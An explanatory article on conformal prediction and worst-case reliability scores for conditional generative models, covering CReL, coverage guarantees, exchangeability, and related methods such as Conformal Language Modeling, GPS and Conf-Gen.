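# Worst-case reliability scores for conditional generative models, built on conformal prediction sets

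## Generative models, similarity metrics and conformal prediction

A conditional generative model is a machine-learning system that produces an output from an input. A captioning model turns a photograph into a sentence, and a text-to-image model turns a sentence, the prompt, into a picture. Developers mostly compare such models by the average quality of their outputs. A worst-case reliability score instead rates a model by the poorest output it is reasonably likely to produce. Conformal prediction gives "reasonably likely" an exact meaning. It is a statistical technique that puts a set of possible values around a prediction, with a miss rate the user chooses in advance. *Conformal Reliability* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposed a score of this kind and a method for computing it, called Conformal ReLiability (CReL).

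### Why one input gives good and bad outputs

Gao and colleagues describe a captioning model that usually writes "A man playing the guitar" for a photograph but on another run writes "A man pointing a gun". The model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a sampling procedure draws from them, so changing the random seed (the number that starts the random draws) can change the sentence. If the neck of the guitar is blurred, "gun" may have a probability of a few per cent, and it will appear if the model is run enough times.

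Most text-to-image models start from random noise and refine it over a few dozen steps, so the same prompt can produce different images. Given the prompt "three cell phones on a wooden table", one noise sample may produce an image of three phones and another an image of four. Inputs also differ in difficulty, so the target model (the conditional generative model under evaluation) can be reliable on plain prompts but erratic on unusual ones.

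### Three similarity metrics

Reading thousands of captions for every new model is impractical, so evaluators use a similarity metric ρ, a function that scores an output against a reference, with higher scores being better. The reference may be the input or a known good output for that input.

The metrics here all work on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network, the encoder, computes from an image or a text, after training that puts items with similar content close together. To compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$, one takes the cosine of the angle between them:

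$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Gao and colleagues use three versions.

- CLIP-SIM compares an image with a text. The CLIP encoders place pictures and sentences in one shared space, so a caption can go straight up against its photograph, or a generated picture against its prompt, and no human-written reference is necessary.
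- BERT-SIM compares a text with a text: the generated caption with a human caption of the same photograph. The encoder is BERT-base, which condenses a whole caption into 768 numbers.
- DINO-SIM compares an image with an image: the generated picture with the real photograph that the prompt describes. It uses features from the vision model DINOv2-base.

CLIP-SIM and BERT-SIM scores are not directly comparable. GIT-large, one of the captioning models in the study, averages about 0.26 on CLIP-SIM and 0.86 on BERT-SIM. A CLIP-SIM of 0.25 is therefore ordinary for a decent caption, although it looks low.

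The metrics also make mistakes. One photograph in the study shows a baby in a bouncy seat chewing on a plastic toy. The caption "my son in his high chair" gets a CLIP-SIM of 0.2529, while a caption that mentions the toy in the baby's mouth gets 0.2306. BERT-SIM has a similar weakness. The human caption of another photograph mentions three cell phones on a wooden table. "Three cell phones are sitting on a table with a wooden surface" scores 0.7509 against that caption, while the vaguer "a group of cell phones sitting on a table" scores 0.8825. Any statistic based on ρ will carry these errors, so a guaranteed bound on CLIP-SIM does not guarantee that the caption is true.

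Averaging also hides the difference between a model that fails badly on a few inputs and one that is slightly worse everywhere, and this difference is critical in medical and driving applications. As an invented example, suppose one captioning model scores 0.25 on every photograph, and a second scores 0.27 on 95% of them and 0.02 on the rest, for which it writes nonsense. The second would rank higher on a leaderboard because its mean is about 0.258.

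### Split conformal prediction

Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group developed conformal prediction in the 1990s, as Bellotti and Zhao (2025) recount in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*. The technique is added to an existing predictor. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) stresses that it measures uncertainty using whatever predictive ability the predictor already has. The most common version, split conformal prediction, uses separate data to fit the predictor and to size the prediction set. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe it roughly as follows.

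1. Train a predictor on one portion of the data, then leave it unchanged.
2. Choose a nonconformity score $s(x,y)$, a number that is large when the output $y$ looks strange for the input $x$ in the light of that predictor.
3. Compute the score on $n$ held-out examples, the calibration data. This gives $s_1,\dots,s_n$.
4. Choose the miscoverage level α, the permitted probability of a miss. Sort the calibration scores and take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$. (The brackets mean "round up".)
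5. For a new input $x$, form the prediction set $C(x)=\{y : s(x,y)\le \hat q\}$, which holds every output that is no stranger than the threshold allows.

The set then contains the actual output with probability at least 1 − α, the confidence level. In textbook uses, this output is a true label, such as a patient's diagnosis. To score a generative model, Gao and colleagues instead use the target model's own output.

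A small case makes the recipe concrete. Suppose an auxiliary predictor guesses, for each photograph, the embedding of the caption that the target model will write. The nonconformity score is the distance between the guess and the embedding of the caption that the target model does write. Nineteen calibration photographs give these scores, already sorted:

0.08, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.17, 0.18, 0.20, 0.21, 0.23, 0.24, 0.26, 0.27, 0.29, 0.32, 0.35, 0.39, 0.46, 0.71

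With α = 0.1, the rule picks number ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, so the threshold is 0.46. For a twentieth photograph, the prediction set contains every caption whose embedding lies within 0.46 of the guess.

Why should that set catch the new caption 90% of the time? The new caption has a score too, though nobody knows it yet. It falls inside the set exactly when its score is at most 0.46, that is, at most the 18th smallest of the nineteen. Now put all twenty scores in one line. If the new photograph came about in the same way as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the twenty places. It is inside the set when it takes one of the first eighteen, and the chance of that is 18/20 = 0.9. In general, for scores without ties,

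$$P\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\big)=\frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil}{n+1}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

Rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage, so the set is hardly larger than it has to be. Ties can only raise the coverage. The argument holds for any $n$, whatever the shape of the data distribution or the quality of the predictor. The first step of the recipe is needed because, if the nineteen photographs had been used to train the predictor, their scores would tend to be smaller than the new one, and the twenty places would no longer be equally likely.

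The guarantee still holds for very small samples, but the prediction set can be too large to be useful. With nineteen scores and α = 0.01, the threshold would be the 20th smallest score. No such score exists, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible caption. A finite threshold requires α to be at least 1/(n + 1), which means at least 9 calibration examples for 90% confidence and 99 for 99%.

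A poor predictor does harm in the same way, by enlarging the prediction set. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case of scores that are random noise, where coverage still holds because the set becomes a large random sample of all possible outputs. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, therefore call the choice of score function the most important decision in applying the method. The choice matters for any worst-case score because the worst member of an oversized set may be an output that the target model would hardly ever produce.

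The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration samples, but a user has only one. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the coverage from a single calibration sample follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For the nineteen photographs this is Beta(18, 2). Its mean is 0.90, but about 8% of such samples would give coverage below 0.80. With 1,000 calibration examples the coverage typically falls between 0.88 and 0.92, and Angelopoulos and Bates recommend using about that many.

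### Exchangeability and what breaks it

The step "equally likely to take any of the twenty places" rests on one assumption. A sequence of random variables $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution:

$$(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)\overset{d}{=}(Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(n)})\quad\text{for every permutation }\sigma .$$

Informally, exchangeability means that the order of the examples carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they are not independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this assumption is much weaker than those of most nonparametric statistics, which usually require the distribution to have some smoothness. Shuffling one dataset and splitting it into calibration and test sets is enough to satisfy it.

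Exchangeability is not guaranteed once a model is deployed. If the calibration prompts describe everyday photographs and users start asking for circuit diagrams, the new scores will probably be higher, and more than a tenth of them will probably exceed the threshold of 0.46. Bellotti and Zhao distinguish selection bias, where the development data come from a different population than the eventual users, from population drift, where the population changes over time. Both can affect prompts. A user who deliberately looks for prompts that make the model fail violates the assumption even more severely.

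If only the mix of prompts changes, while the model's behaviour on each prompt stays the same, there is a known repair. It gives each calibration score a weight equal to the ratio between the new and the old probability of its input, and takes the threshold from the weighted scores. The catch is that someone has to know the ratio. For slower or vaguer changes Angelopoulos and Bates report a bound. Let $\epsilon_i$ be the total variation distance between calibration example $i$ and the new example, meaning the largest gap between the probabilities that their two distributions give to any one event. With independent examples and equal weights, coverage is still at least

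$$1-\alpha-\frac{2}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i .$$

An average distance of 0.05 lowers a 90% guarantee to about 80%. In practice nobody knows the distances, so the bound is more useful as a warning that the guarantee may weaken than as a way to correct for it.

After the target model is updated, the calibration scores still come from the old version's outputs, even if the prompts have not changed. Reweighting the prompts does not fix this, but running the new version on the calibration prompts and recomputing the scores does. This takes less work than in most applications of conformal prediction, because the outputs to be covered come from the model itself and need no human labels.

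### Coverage on average and coverage for each prompt

Even with perfect exchangeability, the guarantee concerns an average over inputs, called marginal coverage. Suppose 90% of prompts are easy ("a red apple on a table") and 10% are hard ("seven clocks, each showing a different time"). Sets that contain the actual picture for 97% of the easy prompts and 27% of the hard ones have a marginal coverage of 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.90. The guarantee holds, but someone who mostly types hard prompts gets sets that are usually wrong. The recipe with the nineteen photographs is prone to this problem because it applies the same radius of 0.46 to every input, which is larger than necessary where the target model is predictable and too small where it is not.

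Conditional coverage is the stronger property that most users would assume they were getting:

$$P\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\mid X_{n+1}=x\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha\quad\text{for almost every }x .$$

Conditional coverage cannot be guaranteed in a useful form without assumptions about the distribution. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates a result of Vovk and of Lei and Wasserman for numerical outputs. If a method achieves conditional coverage for every possible distribution, its prediction sets have infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly. The calibration data almost surely contain no other example with exactly that input, so they cannot rule out that outputs behave quite differently there, and only an unbounded set is safe against every possibility. Text prompts are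 finite strings, and each has some probability above zero, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. But a prompt that comes up once in ten million is still unlikely to appear in the calibration data, so the same problem remains in practice.

Barber and colleagues asked for coverage of 1 − α within every group of inputs that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to get this is to demand marginal coverage of 1 − αδ. Misses then have a total probability of at most αδ, so even if they all fall in one group of share δ, that group's miss rate is at most α. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, this means using 99% sets instead of 90% sets. Their main theorem shows that, for continuously distributed inputs, no distribution-free method can do essentially better than this crude one in the expected length of its sets. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025)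 cites similar impossibility results for the conditional mean and median, so targeting the average output for a given input instead of the output itself does not avoid the problem.

Coverage can be guaranteed within groups of prompts if the groups are defined beforehand. If the evaluator can sort prompts into easy and hard from the prompt alone, calibrating separately within each group gives each its own threshold and guarantee, but leaves less calibration data per group. Newer methods go further by adding assumptions or accepting approximation. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization*, start from the same impossibility result. They let both the shape and size of the set adapt during calibration, and aim for a small mean squared error in coverage across inputs. For a single unfamiliar prompt, then, "90%"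 still describes the procedure's coverage over many prompts.

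## The worst-case score and what it promises

The reliability score of Gao and colleagues is the lowest value that the similarity metric ρ takes anywhere in a prediction set. Let $\hat Y$ be the output that the target model produces for an input $X$, $C(X)$ a prediction set for that output, and ref the reference against which ρ rates it. Then the score is

$$m(X)=\min_{\hat y\in C(X)}\rho(\hat y,\text{ref}),\qquad\text{with}\quad P\big(\hat Y\in C(X)\big)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

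In an invented example, the prediction set for a photograph of a guitarist contains three captions: "A man playing the guitar" with a CLIP-SIM of 0.27, "A man with an instrument" with 0.24, and "A man pointing a gun" with 0.16. The worst-case score is 0.16, the lowest of the three, whichever caption the model writes on a given run.

### The set covers the model's output

The set has to cover whatever the target model produces, right or wrong. If a captioning model writes "a dog" under every photograph, a set containing only that caption covers its output 100% of the time, even when the photograph shows no dog. Coverage therefore doesn't indicate quality. The score reflects quality only through ρ, which compares the members of the set with the reference.

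Gao and colleagues allow the reference to be either the input or a true output. CLIP-SIM uses the input, so an evaluator can compute the score for a new photograph before the model has captioned it. BERT-SIM needs a true caption and DINO-SIM a true photograph, and these exist only for labelled test data. With those two metrics, an evaluator can use the score to grade a model on a benchmark but not to warn a user about a new prompt.

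The guitar and gun example is about random seeds, but the probability in the definition is also taken over inputs. Calibration uses one output per input, and Gao and colleagues write the target model as a function with a single output for each input. Even if a model always writes the same caption for the same photograph, its set will usually have more than one member, because the auxiliary predictor cannot forecast that caption exactly. The set's size therefore reflects the predictor's errors as well as the variation between runs.

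### Why the score is a floor

The proof takes two lines. If $\hat Y$ lies in $C(X)$, its metric value is one of the values over which the minimum runs, so it is at least $m(X)$. Hence

$$P\big(\rho(\hat Y,\text{ref})\ge m(X)\big)\ \ge\ P\big(\hat Y\in C(X)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves the same inequality for an agent whose utility depends on an unknown state. The reliability score is the case where the state is the model's output, the utility is ρ and there is no action to choose. The argument holds for a set of any shape and any form of ρ. It requires the true minimum, because a search that stops too early returns a higher number, which may not be a valid lower bound.

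"Worst-case" is a slightly misleading name, because with α = 0.1 up to a tenth of all outputs may fall below the floor, by any amount. In the guitar photograph, "gun" had a probability of only a few per cent, so a set with 90% coverage can omit the caption about the gun. The score would then be 0.24 instead of 0.16. To ensure that the set includes a caption with a probability of 3%, the evaluator would need α below 0.03 and coverage for that particular photograph, which conformal prediction does not guarantee. The floor, like the set, is valid only on average over inputs, so for the hard prompts in the earlier example it could fail up to 73% of the time.

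The score takes the minimum over the set rather than, say, the average because a conformal set does not rank its members by probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that such sets come without a quantitative assessment of risk, which suggests a cautious rule. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) makes the link to worst-case reasoning precise for a decision maker who knows nothing about the outcome except a prediction set with marginal coverage, and who wants the highest utility that can be guaranteed with probability 1 − α. For α below one half, choosing the action with the best worst case in the set is optimal against the least favourable distribution compatible with the coverage.

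An evaluator of a generative model can learn more than that decision maker by running the model a thousand times on one prompt and counting how often ρ falls below any given value. The result of Kiyani and colleagues therefore supports using the minimum only when the prediction set is the only information available.

### How far below the outputs the floor can lie

An output outside the set can still have a metric value above the set's minimum, so the floor usually holds more often than the set contains the output. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2014) discusses the same gap for decisions that must satisfy a constraint for every outcome in an uncertainty set. Many outcomes outside the set also satisfy the constraint, and much smaller sets often give the same guarantee. For a reliability score, this gap means that the floor is lower than it has to be.

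A Gaussian example puts numbers on this. Let the output be a point in the plane whose two coordinates are independent standard normal variables, and let the metric be the first coordinate. The disc around the origin that contains the output 90% of the time has radius

$$\sqrt{-2\ln 0.1}\approx 2.15 .$$

The prediction set's worst member is its leftmost point, so the score is −2.15. The first coordinate falls below −2.15 in only 1.6% of draws, so the floor holds 98.4% of the time. The highest floor that holds 90% of the time is the coordinate's 10% quantile, −1.28.

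With more dimensions the gap grows quickly. The true quantile stays at −1.28 throughout, while the score from a 90% ball keeps falling:

| Dimensions | Radius of the 90% ball | Score | Chance of an output below the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | −1.64 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2.15 | −2.15 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 4.00 | −4.00 | 0.00003 |
| 50 | 7.95 | −7.95 | about 10⁻¹⁵ |

In 50 dimensions a typical output lies about 7 units from the centre, because its squared distance averages 50. That distance is spread over 50 coordinates, each about 1 in size. The ball must extend that far in every direction, so it also contains a point whose entire distance lies in the first coordinate, and this point sets the score. The model would produce an output that bad about once in 10¹⁵ runs. Lam and Qian (2019), in *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty*, give the general form for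 a linear function of a standard Gaussian vector, where the radius of the covering ball grows with the square root of the dimension but the exact quantile does not depend on the dimension.

Gao and colleagues also use 50 latent dimensions for captions and pictures, but the ball is an idealisation. CReL instead fits its region to the target model's outputs, and its metric is a cosine, which cannot fall below −1. The numbers in the table therefore do not estimate how much CReL understates a model's quality.

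A set of a different shape closes the gap entirely. The half-plane of all points whose first coordinate is at least −1.28 also contains the output 90% of the time, and its minimum is −1.28. Simeone proves that this always works when the coverage holds for the given input $x$:

$$\max_{C:\;P(\hat Y\in C\,\mid\,x)\ge 1-\alpha}\ \ \min_{\hat y\in C}\rho(\hat y,\text{ref})\;=\;q_\alpha(x),$$

where $q_\alpha(x)$ is the α-quantile of the metric value for that input, known in finance as the value at risk. One direction follows from the two-line proof, because any minimum over a covering set is a valid floor and no valid floor can exceed the quantile. For the other direction, take the set of all outputs whose metric value is at least $q_\alpha(x)$. It has the required coverage, and its minimum is no lower than the quantile.

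The best reliability score that a set with this coverage can give is therefore an ordinary quantile of ρ. Building the ideal set requires already knowing that quantile, so the set adds nothing to the score. This is the reason to bound the metric value directly, without a set. The set can still provide an example, since its worst member is a concrete output that an evaluator can look at.

Oversized sets also occur outside Gaussian toy examples. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) reports that conformal sets for ambiguous text tasks are often wide, especially in tutoring, where it is unclear which teaching strategy is right. Wide sets can hurt methods that choose a text by its worst case. Lowering the confidence level would narrow the sets but cause more misses. The same trade-off applies to the reliability score, although it rates a model instead of choosing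 a text.

### Volume and metric value

Gao and colleagues also treat the score as a new answer to the older question of which of two valid prediction sets is better. Coverage alone cannot decide this, because a set of all possible outputs has perfect coverage. *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* (2025) gives the usual criterion of size, which means a count for labels and typically volume for numerical outputs. The smaller set is more efficient, a property statisticians also call sharpness.

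Gao and colleagues object that the volume of a set of images or texts is intractable to compute and, more importantly, unrelated to ρ. The model that writes "a dog" under every photograph has a set with a single member, which is as sharp as a set can be by size. A model that chooses among fifty accurate descriptions of a kitchen would have a much larger set, but the minimum of CLIP-SIM should rank it higher, because even its least apt description fits the kitchen better than "a dog" does. In the Gaussian example, the difference in size is even more extreme. The disc has an area of about 14.5 and the half-plane has an infinite area, yet the half-plane gives the higher floor.

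This is a good argument against using volume to measure quality, but the score still depends on the set's size. Adding members to a set can lower its minimum but never raise it, so a loosely fitted set can lower the score even if the target model is excellent. That is useful when statisticians compare two conformal methods on the same data, because the tighter method should score higher. Gao and colleagues, however, use the score to compare target models, and two equally good models can get different scores because the auxiliary predictor forecasts one model's outputs better than the other's.

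Part of the remedy is to use the metric to construct the set. *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that standard conformal methods are deliberately designed not to consider how the set will be used. Its methods include a task-specific cost in the construction and keep the usual coverage guarantee. In its experiments, the resulting sets often had significantly lower costs than standard ones. For a reliability score, the natural cost would penalize sets over which the minimum of ρ is low. CReL partly follows this approach by using ρ to train its encoder and decoder, but the half-spaces that bound its region do not depend on where ρ is low.

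### Averaging the floors over a test set

Each score so far applies to one input, but comparing models requires one number per model. Averaging the scores over a test set gives such a number, and the model-level results of Gao and colleagues are averages of this kind. However, the average is not a floor for any particular output. Suppose half the photographs have a floor of 0.30, the other half have a floor of 0.00, and every caption scores 0.01 above its own floor. Every individual floor holds, but the average floor is 0.15, and half the captions score only 0.01.

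The average score is also not a strict lower bound on the model's mean quality, because the output's metric value can be far below the score on inputs where the set misses. Cosines range from −1 to 1, so the difference is at most 2. With a miss rate of at most α, the mean metric value is therefore at least the average score minus 2α. For α = 0.1, this bound allows the mean to be 0.2 below the average score, a gap about as large as a typical CLIP-SIM value.

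Averaging also brings back some of the problem that the score was supposed to solve. The two invented captioning models from before, the steady one and the one that writes nonsense for one photograph in twenty, show how. If both have perfect prediction sets, which contain only the caption that the model actually writes, each floor equals that caption's CLIP-SIM. The average floor is then the mean CLIP-SIM, and the model that sometimes writes nonsense still comes first. The minimum captures variation within the set for one photograph, but the average hides differences between photographs. An evaluator who cares about those differences can report the distribution of the scores, or the share of inputs that score below some limit.

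Kiyani and colleagues use the same combination of per-input floors, a marginal guarantee and an average. They call the floors utility certificates and choose prediction sets that maximize the average certificate. Their solution gives each input $x$ its own coverage $t(x)$ and requires only that these average to at least 1 − α, so inputs on which extra coverage would greatly reduce utility can get less coverage.

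A reliability score can rise without any improvement in the model if coverage is required only on average across prompts. In an invented example, 90% of prompts are easy and have a metric value of 0.30 on every run. On the other 10%, the model is equally likely to produce a good picture (0.25) or a bad one (−0.05). If every prompt must have 90% coverage, the prediction sets for the hard prompts have to include the bad pictures, and the average floor is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × (−0.05) = 0.265. If only overall coverage must reach 90%, those sets can leave out the bad pictures. Coverage on the hard prompts then falls to 50%, but overall coverage is still 95%. The average floor rises to 0.295, although the model's outputs have not changed and the floor now fails on half of the runs with hard prompts.

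## Kinds of conformal sets for generated text and images

The reliability score requires a prediction set that contains the target model's own output with probability 1 − α. Most conformal methods for generative models build sets for other purposes, such as giving a user several answers of which at least one is right. Whether the minimum of a similarity metric over such a set is meaningful depends on what the set covers and the form of its guarantee.

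### Sampling until one text is acceptable

The standard conformal recipe checks every possible output against a threshold, which is impossible for a language model because it can write an unlimited number of texts. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) builds the set by sampling instead. It assumes an admission function, a yes-or-no test of whether a text is good enough for its prompt. For a new prompt, where the test result is unknown, the method works as follows.

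1. Draw a text from the model.
2. Reject it if its estimated quality is below a threshold $\lambda_2$, or if its similarity to a text already in the set is above a threshold $\lambda_1$. In the experiments, the quality estimate is the model's own probability for the text, adjusted for length, and the similarity measure is ROUGE-L, which counts overlapping words.
3. If the text passes both checks, add it to the set.
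4. Stop when a confidence score for the whole set reaches a third threshold, $\lambda_3$, or after 20 draws. The confidence score can be, for example, the highest quality estimate in the set or the sum of all of them.

Calibration has to find values for the three thresholds. Quach and colleagues run many combinations on the calibration prompts and count the failures, meaning prompts for which the set contains no acceptable text. If a combination's true failure rate were above α, a very low count would be unlikely. With $n$ calibration prompts, the probability of so few failures is at most

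$$P\big(\text{Binomial}(n,\alpha)\le \text{number of failures}\big).$$

For 100 prompts and α = 0.1, this is 0.024 for four failures and 0.058 for five. At a significance level of δ = 0.05, a combination would pass with four failures but not with five. Testing many combinations raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. To prevent this, Quach and colleagues rank the combinations on separate data, test them in that order and stop at the first one that does not pass. They then choose one of those that passed, looking for small sets and few wasted draws. If none passes, the method returns no set.

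The resulting guarantee has two levels:

$$P\Big(P\big(\text{some } y\in C(X)\text{ is acceptable}\mid\text{calibration data}\big)\ge 1-\alpha\Big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

The inner probability is over new prompts and the outer one is over calibration samples. This is stricter than the usual conformal guarantee, which holds only on average over calibration samples. With δ = 0.05, at most 5% of calibration samples give thresholds that fail on more than a fraction α of new prompts.

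In one experiment, Quach and colleagues used 176,078 chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR dataset to train a small model to write radiology reports. A report counts as acceptable if all 14 labels that a second model, CheXbert, extracts from it match those extracted from the radiologist's report. In 100 trials on 15,658 held-out X-rays, with 30% used for calibration and 70% for testing, the average failure rate often came close to the permitted level but never exceeded it.

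For one X-ray with some scarring in the lungs, the method stopped after three reports. The first described a partly collapsed lobe and a deformed vertebra, and the second described plaques that suggest asbestos exposure. Only the third, which mentioned scarring, matched on CheXbert's labels. Quach and colleagues note that even this report put the scarring in the wrong lung, but the labels do not record the side. The guarantee depends on the admission function just as a reliability score depends on ρ.

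Summarizing a news article took even more draws. The first acceptable summary came on the 19th, when the set already contained seven unacceptable ones.

### Predicting how many samples are necessary

In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025) obtain sets of the same kind with a single calibrated number. Their method, Generative Prediction Sets (GPS), determines how many texts to draw before drawing any.

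Let $K$ be the number of draws up to and including the first acceptable text. A set of $k$ draws contains an acceptable text exactly when $K\le k$, so the problem of covering a text becomes the much easier one of finding an upper bound for a whole number. If every draw is acceptable with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $k$ draws all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. To keep this at or below α, one needs

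$$k=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-p)}\right\rceil .$$

For p = 0.3 and α = 0.1, that is 7 draws.

In practice $p$ is unknown and differs between prompts, so GPS trains a predictor to estimate it from the prompt. Calibration corrects for possible errors in this estimate. For each calibration prompt, Shahrokhi and colleagues record how far $K$ exceeds the predicted number of draws, or zero if it does not. They add the conformal quantile of these excesses to the prediction for a new prompt. If the prediction is 7 and the quantile is 2, GPS draws 9 texts. The limit in the experiments is 25 draws. If the corrected prediction is higher, GPS abstains, which formally means returning the set of all possible texts. An abstention therefore counts as coverage, so a fair comparison requires reporting how often each method abstains.

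Shahrokhi and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They adjusted GPS to meet the same two-level guarantee, with δ = 0.05. At α = 0.2, the four variants of Conformal Language Modeling had average abstention rates of 82% to 91%. GPS abstained on 4% of problems and drew about 20 answers for each of the others. At α = 0.25, the abstention rates were 16% to 32% for Conformal Language Modeling and zero for GPS, which needed fewer than four draws on average. Meeting the guarantee is almost trivial at α = 0.3 and above, because a single answer from GPT-4o-mini was correct about 78% of the time.

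These GPS figures come from a variant whose predictor uses the internal activations of another small model, Phi-2, as Phi-2 processes the prompt. A simpler variant, which uses only the probability of the prompt, abstained on 84% of problems at α = 0.2, so most of the advantage at that level comes from predicting which problems are hard.

### Why the worst text has no such guarantee

Suppose the admission function accepts a text whenever ρ is at least some limit $t$. Both methods then guarantee that

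$$\max_{y\in C(X)}\rho(y,\text{ref})\ge t$$

with high probability, whereas the reliability score takes the minimum. Further draws can raise the maximum but not the minimum. For the X-ray with scarring, the minimum would probably come from the asbestos report or the collapsed lobe, and the guarantee puts no limit on how bad such a report can be. The set also need not contain the report that the model writes on its next run, since long reports rarely repeat word for word.

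A plain set of samples does provide a floor, but for a different reason. If we draw $k$ independent samples for one prompt and then one more, the last falls below all the others with probability at most $1/(k+1)$, by the same ranking argument as for the nineteen photographs. GPS fixes $k$ before sampling, so this argument applies to its sets, and nine draws give a floor that holds with at least 90% probability for that prompt. However, this probability depends on $k$, not on α. On an easy prompt, GPS may draw a single text, and the floor is then guaranteed only with 50% probability.

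The argument fails for Conformal Language Modeling because its quality check removes texts to which the model assigns low probability, and these may be the worst ones. Its stopping rule also depends on the texts drawn so far.

### Conf-Gen and the average rating

Coverage is all or nothing, but many judgements about generated outputs come in degrees. Conformal risk control handles these by giving a guarantee on the expected value of a rating instead of a probability of coverage. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to generative models. The model produces a sequence of outputs for an input, and a selection rule picks some of them. The rule has one parameter, λ, and larger values mean more caution. An admissibility function $A$ then gives the selection a non-negative rating. Human judges can supply the ratings, so the method does not need an automatic metric.

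Let $A_i(\lambda)$ be the rating for calibration example $i$ and β the average rating that the user wants. Conf-Gen picks the smallest λ for which

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n A_i(\lambda)\ \ge\ \frac{n+1}{n}\,\beta .$$

The factor $(n+1)/n$ ensures that the average over all $n+1$ examples is at least β even if the new example's rating is zero. With 26 calibration examples and β = 0.9, the calibration average must reach 0.935.

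The guarantee that the expected rating of a new selection is at least β also requires that a more cautious setting does not lower the ratings. Conf-Gen requires this only in conditional expectation, rather than for every example as conformal risk control does, so a more cautious setting may occasionally produce a worse selection.

What the guarantee means depends on how $A$ combines the ratings of several outputs. If $A$ takes the highest rating, Conf-Gen gives the same kind of guarantee as Conformal Language Modeling. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues compared the two on trivia questions, with up to 20 answers per question from Meta's LLaMA-13B. Conf-Gen returned shorter lists for most targets up to 0.84. At 0.85 and above, no finite λ was sufficient and its lists grew to their maximum length.

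If $A$ takes the lowest rating, the guarantee applies to the worst selected output. The selection rule keeps only outputs whose estimated quality is above λ. Raising λ removes outputs, which cannot lower the lowest rating among those that remain. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues show that an earlier method, conformal factuality, is a special case of this approach. Conformal factuality splits an answer into claims and removes doubtful ones until all the remaining claims are correct with the chosen probability. Quach and colleagues use a similar procedure to select reliable sentences from their generated reports.

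This method comes closest to a worst-case guarantee, but it covers only the outputs that survive the filter. Suppose one model writes 18 bad answers out of 20 and another writes none. If the quality estimate reliably identifies bad answers, both models can meet the same target β. The user also chooses β in advance, so it cannot be used to rank the models. The models differ in how many of their answers the filter removes.

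A guaranteed average of 0.9 can also cover very different outcomes. The worst selected output may be rated 0.9 every time, or it may be rated 0 in a tenth of cases and 1 in the rest. For yes-or-no ratings the average is a probability, but for a metric such as CLIP-SIM, guaranteeing the average is weaker than guaranteeing that the rating meets a set minimum 90% of the time.

#### The experiment on copied images

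The image experiment with Conf-Gen addresses copying by the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5, which produces near-copies of its training images for certain prompts. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues started from such prompts and had a language model change the words one at a time, beginning with those that contributed most to the copying. They generated a new image from each version of the prompt. How strongly a prompt steers the generator serves as a warning signal, because unusually strong steering tends to indicate a copy. The selection rule takes the first image for which this signal falls below a threshold set by calibration.

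Ten people rated each image as "bad" (a copy or near-copy), "medium" (not a copy, but too different from the original) or "good" (similar in content and style without being a copy). The rating $A$ was the share of people who did not choose "bad". For β = 0.9, the guarantee would be that on average at least 90% of raters do not rate the selected image "bad".

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues report that the test results agreed with the guarantee. A large share of the selected images' ratings were "good", so the method did not succeed merely by choosing unrelated pictures. However, only 52 original images remained after removing dead links and duplicates, half for calibration and half for testing. A test this small could easily miss a modest shortfall from the guarantee. The theory also requires that more heavily changed prompts lead to less copying on average, which is plausible but not certain.

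The output in this experiment is a single image, so there is no set to take a minimum over. A high rating also does not indicate whether the image fits the prompt, because "medium" images count as successes.

### Intervals for pixels

Other methods put an interval around each pixel. *How to Trust Your Diffusion Model* (Teneggi, Tivnan and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal risk control to do this for diffusion models, which refine random noise into a picture. It covers tasks that turn one image into another, such as cleaning up a noisy medical scan, where wide intervals show a doctor which parts of the cleaned-up scan are uncertain.

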